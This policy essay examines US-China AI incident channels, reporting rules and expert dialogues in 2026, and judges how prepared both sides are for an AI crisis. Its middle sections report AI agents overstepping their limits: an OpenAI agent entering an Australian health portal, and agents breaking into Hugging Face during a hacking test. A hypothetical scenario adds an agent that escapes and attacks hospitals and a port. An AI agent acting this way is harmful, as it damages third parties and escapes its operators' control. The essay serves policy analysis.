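Economic officials then took up much of the subject. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, discussed AI and trade with He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, shortly before the presidents met in Washington in September, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also treats the AI talks as part of economic and trade consultations. On 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would set up a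 channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They would also hold a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own Track II dialogue, that the AI dialogue would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also said the governments were establishing the direct channel. The channel was apparently not yet working more than six weeks after the announcement.

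The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. In September he had been reluctant to add any for fear of losing the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the joint guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication about AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The two men expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. By late November neither government seems to have said publicly who would staff the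 incident channel.

Bessent added that the presidents had agreed on human control of military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in any military decision the technology makes and that it should not act autonomously in major military actions. An air defence battery that fires automatically at an incoming drone would violate the first version and probably comply with the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. When American and Soviet negotiators disagreed in 1962 over what "small" meant, they had memoranda to compare afterwards.

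Even the name used for AI could cause trouble. The Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence", and the White House said in September that the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Researchers usually reserve the word for systems that far surpass people at almost everything. A Chinese officer who received notice of a "super intelligence incident" would have to know that it might concern an ordinary program for writing code. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has been compiling its glossary to address this kind of problem.

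### What the channel would carry

A channel between governments can carry only information the governments have. Lee and Hedlin argue in their October 2026 article, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, that this is the more urgent problem, because AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information such a channel would need.

No federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. In September, leading companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to finding and fixing security problems, but it does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is working out how companies should report breaches,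 but it has no regulatory powers, so another authority would have to make its recommendations binding.

The American government would also need people who can judge what a company tells it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the government's main centre for testing AI at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the centre would have about $250,000 for each if it spent its whole budget on testing them.

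China has the opposite difficulty. The government has wide authority over technology companies, and its internet regulator recently required security testing, traceable models and protection against loss of control. But several ministries and commissions share oversight, and none is a specialised AI safety body with a clear mandate. A warning from Washington might therefore reach an official who has the power to act but must first find out which agency employs someone who understands it. Beijing sent diplomats to Geneva in 2024, and a diplomat staffing the Chinese end of the channel would face the same problem.

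Scientists in the dialogues could help officials before any crisis by telling them who in each country tests models and which office holds which data. A competent official could collect this information in a few weeks of phone calls, but nobody seems to have done so for the channel.

### Two breaches and who was told

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

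The notice came 72 to 101 days after the entry. The company took at least a month to find out what its agent had done, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A faster international link would not have shortened the delay, because Australia is a close ally of the United States and an official could have telephoned Canberra at any time. Better monitoring would have shortened the period before August, and a rule setting a deadline for telling the government would have shortened the rest.

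The breach at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, came to light faster. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11–13 July during a test of their hacking skills, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August. For at least four days, the victim and the public knew about the attack but not whose agents had carried it out. OpenAI identified the agents because it could examine its own systems.

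No public account of either incident mentions a scientist who warned a colleague abroad. This is weak evidence about what networks can do, since such a call would leave no public trace. Neither case was a confrontation between the United States and China, which is what the dialogues exist for. Still, the dialogues would have been badly placed to help. IDAIS apparently had no signatories from OpenAI, and its professors could not have known what an agent had done on a company's servers in June.

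A colleague inside the company might have known in August, but he would have had to break his employer's confidence to tell an Australian scientist, who would then have had to persuade a ministry to act on a rumour. Dialogues could still help indirectly if they led companies to regard prompt notice as normal. At their Venice meeting in September 2024, IDAIS participants asked for incident reporting, two years before OpenAI notified Canberra.

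### Three days of an invented attack

The following case is hypothetical. An AI agent of unknown origin attacks computer systems in China and the United States.

Early on the first day, the scheduling system of a Chinese port fails. Some hours later, several American hospitals lose access to their records. Security staff in each country find an intruder that tries thousands of approaches an hour and rewrites its own tools when one fails. Both groups suspect an AI agent, but neither knows about the other.

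At this point officials have to find out whether an attack is taking place. They had some practice in November 2026, when technical failures struck American systems on four successive working days. The failures included a nationwide halt to air travel and disruptions at Microsoft and the National Security Agency. On 18 November, six days after the first failure, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and no state was behind them, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). Rediff's *Microsoft, FAA, bank outages unrelated, no hostile actor involved* (2026) reports him saying that whether a state is responsible is among the first questions officials ask.

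In the invented case, American officials must first contact the hospitals, the cyber agencies and every company whose model could power such an agent. Foreign scientists cannot help with that. What the officials most need to learn from abroad is whether China has been hit too.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this fact could matter. Suppose officials in Washington think there is a 50 per cent chance that the Chinese state is behind the attack, and that Chinese systems would suffer in 10 per cent of cases if the state were responsible and 60 per cent if someone else were. Once the officials know for certain that a Chinese port is down, the chance that the state is responsible falls to about 14 per cent.

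But the Americans would know this only from a report, and a government that had launched the attack might pretend to be a victim. If a guilty government would make this claim half the time, and an innocent victim would always report the damage, the report lowers the probability of guilt only to about 45 per cent. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on whether the Americans can believe the source. An American engineer who has known a Chinese counterpart for years, and who receives a sample of the attacker's code from him within hours, has better evidence than an official denial, because the code would be hard to invent in that time.

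The few company researchers who have signed IDAIS statements might make such a call to carry messages, which could be useful on the first day. The attempt might also fail completely, because a Chinese employee would need great courage to send a foreigner evidence of an attack on a port, and an American company's lawyers would probably forbid its staff to do the same.

On the second day investigators trace the agent. It is running on rented servers in the United States, using a modified version of a freely downloadable model from a Chinese company, and a shell company in a third country pays the bills. The agent therefore has links to at least three countries, but nobody knows who started it or whether that person wanted an attack. It may have escaped from a test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

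Each government is inclined to notice whatever lets it blame the other. According to AsiaOne, Bessent has already said that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An American adviser who hears that the model is Chinese may look no further, and a Chinese adviser may do the same on hearing that the servers are American. Experts would need to reach the few advisers who will brief each president before anyone makes a public accusation.

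The Brookings–Tsinghua members suit this task better than the computer scientists. Colin Kahl and Ryan Hass have worked in government and know how such a briefing comes about. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian and Fu Ying have the nearest equivalent experience. Each could explain to their own government what the other probably means by an odd phrase. If a Chinese notice mentioned "abnormal model behaviour", for example, Washington would want to know whether this meant a software fault or a loss of control. The members have also spent years discussing accidents in which nobody knew at first whose machine had failed. They would be interpreting the other government, as Ambassador Thompson did in 1967.

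The second day is also when an unauthorised message could do the most harm. Suppose Xiao tells Hass that she thinks Beijing would accept a joint statement calling the episode an accident. If Hass passes this on and a tired official hears it as an offer, Washington may wait for a proposal nobody in Beijing has made, then feel deceived when the Chinese foreign ministry issues a protest instead. American officials made this mistake with Scali's lunch in 1962. The message could also be a fake, since an agent capable of such attacks might be able to imitate a voice on the telephone. Old friends have a small advantage here because they can ask each other something only the real person would know.

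By the third day the presidents want to do something together. They might order hosting companies in both countries to cut off the servers, exchange technical descriptions of the agent, and promise not to retaliate for 48 hours. Officials need a text within the day. A usable one would settle at least:

- which events a government must report, in words both languages render alike;
- who sends the notice, who must acknowledge it, and how soon;
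- which technical data go with it, and who may see them;
- what each side will refrain from while the investigation goes on.

The dialogues have discussed most of these points and could contribute most here. But Kahl's list and the Venice statement still only name the topics. In July 1963 negotiators agreed on a test ban in ten days because they already had a draft treaty, proposed eleven months earlier. On the third day of this attack, frightened officials would have to write definitions from scratch in two languages, with no time to ask the companies whether the deadlines were realistic.

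If these contacts changed any advisers' minds, they would have done so before the crisis. The IDAIS scientists have argued since 2023 that an AI agent can attack without orders from any government. Advisers who already accept this will at least consider an accident on the second day of the crisis. An adviser who first hears the argument during the attack, from a scientist with Chinese friends, may well take it for an excuse.

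### Who can reach whom

The value of knowing a counterpart depends on how long that person stays involved and keeps their access. Official contacts can be lost suddenly. In November the White House replaced its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies from the Defense Department, after criticism of its response to the outages. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* also reports that senators were holding up several other nominees, and that the nominee to lead the main civilian cyber agency had faced hard questions. A Chinese official who had spent the summer getting to know Cairncross would have had to start over with Davies. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams, by contrast, have changed little.

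Their own access to government is less certain. Kahl served under Biden, and a call from him might have little effect in Trump's White House. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead on the subject, come from economic policy, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua members mostly know people in defence and diplomacy. The National Committee, which had Bessent as a guest in November, may have better access to the relevant American office than either of the two AI groups. But a speech at a dinner or a conference is weak evidence of access, since ministers give them to many organisations.

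It is harder to judge whether any of the Chinese participants, even Fu Ying or Andrew Yao, could get a message to a senior leader within hours. Chinese specialists might also have to ask permission before talking to a foreigner in a crisis, and the delay could use up any time the personal contact had saved.

Politics may discourage the Americans as well. The Commerce Department tightened rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An American researcher might reasonably worry about how a call to a Beijing laboratory during an attack would later look to an investigator. Pugwash scientists with similar worries in 1960 had months to decide what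 to do and a committee to share responsibility.

A simple rule would reduce the risk of confusion about mandates. Private callers would say that they speak for nobody, stick to facts, and immediately give a written note to their own government's duty officer. Recipients would do the same. Claims about what a government wants would go only through the official channel. Officials could still read too much into a call, but the rule would remind them to ask who was behind it.

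### The pace of persuasion

The scientists' case against missile defence took eight years to lead to a treaty. Expert networks have much less time with AI, because a model would no longer be in use after eight years of persuading a government about it. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to carry out cyberattacks, and by June the president had signed an order meant to let the government see more of new models before their release. By November companies and agencies were patching so many weaknesses found by AI that the patches themselves caused outages.

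Much of the persuading may already have happened without the scientists, though. Officials have seen from the year's incidents that an agent can get out of control. In eight weeks, Trump went from reluctance about new guardrails to announcing joint ones, and he told reporters that the technology may be "too super". It is also easier to convince a leader that a program that can break into hospitals is dangerous than it was to convince one that missile defence was. Washington and Beijing still have not agreed on what to do about the danger, and they disagree strongly over chips.

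A technical description of the most capable AI models goes out of date in months, but an agreed form for a notice, a list of who answers and a promise about what not to do during an investigation could last for years with small revisions. The hotline agreement of 1963 outlived several generations of equipment. The pace of AI is therefore a weaker objection to the dialogues if they concentrate on procedure than if they try to agree on what future systems will be able to do, a question on which the Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua group already disagree among themselves.

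Some kinds of preparation need both sides to take part. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or prolong a war are still lacking. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless someone defines which decisions belong to humans. Jacquelyn Schneider's exercises for the Brookings–Tsinghua group are the sort of work he has in mind. An American staff could write such scenarios alone, but it would have to guess where Chinese officers see the danger.

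### Dividing money and senior people's time

Nobody has published a cost comparison of a standing dialogue and a duty office, but rough estimates of the working time each takes give some idea.

| Effort | Rough size | What it provides in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One meeting the size of IDAIS in Shanghai | 32 signatories for 4 days, or 128 days of mostly senior people's time | Acquaintances, and any text the meeting has finished |
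| One duty desk staffed at all hours | 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, or five to six full-time staff | Somebody who answers at 3 a.m. and knows whom to wake |
| A drafted agreement on incidents | Perhaps six people for two working weeks, or 60 days, plus revisions | A text for officials to send or sign |
| A notification rule | Little time to write, much political effort to pass | Facts from companies by a deadline |

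The meeting figures leave out travel, preparation and organisers' salaries. The drafting figure is a guess and assumes that the six already know the subject.

By this count, a desk uses as many working days in a year as eight or nine large meetings. The two hardly compete for the same people, since the meetings draw scientists such as Turing Award winners and the desk needs officers who can work night shifts. They do not always compete for the same money either. Private foundations have paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, but a foundation cannot hire the official who answers for the United States. Governments have to pay for that official and for testing, and the American testing budget is small.

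Senior people's time is scarcer but easier to redirect. A former under secretary can spend a week each year discussing the future of AI with Chinese scholars or working with them to turn a list of headings into a draft. They would probably get to know each other about as well either way, and drafting would also produce a text a negotiator could use. The sixty days in the table are less than half the senior time that one large meeting takes. IDAIS could hold its next meeting as a drafting session for a smaller group and lose little except some signatures.

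The notification rule probably deserves the most political effort. In the Australian case it would have addressed the part of the delay that legislation could remove, whether or not anyone in Canberra knew someone at OpenAI. Without such a rule, a duty officer may have nothing to pass on, and the network has to wait for rumours from company staff. Experts can help by agreeing across borders on what a report should contain, so that American and Chinese reports cover the same facts. The obligation has to come from each country's legislators or regulators, and Congress has not yet passed one.

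Paying for new dialogue series is harder to justify unless they bring in people whom the existing ones lack. The obvious people to add are company staff who investigate incidents, since they hold the facts and almost never meet their foreign counterparts. Their employers would worry about leaks, but discussing how to report a breach requires far less secret information than discussing how to build a model. A few duty officers could also attend, which would make the meeting Track 1.5 and let them meet the people on their contact list.

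The participants could also practise, as the hotline's operators did. Once a month the two AI duty desks could send each other a mock incident report, time the acknowledgement, and ask an expert from each country whether the other side had understood the report.
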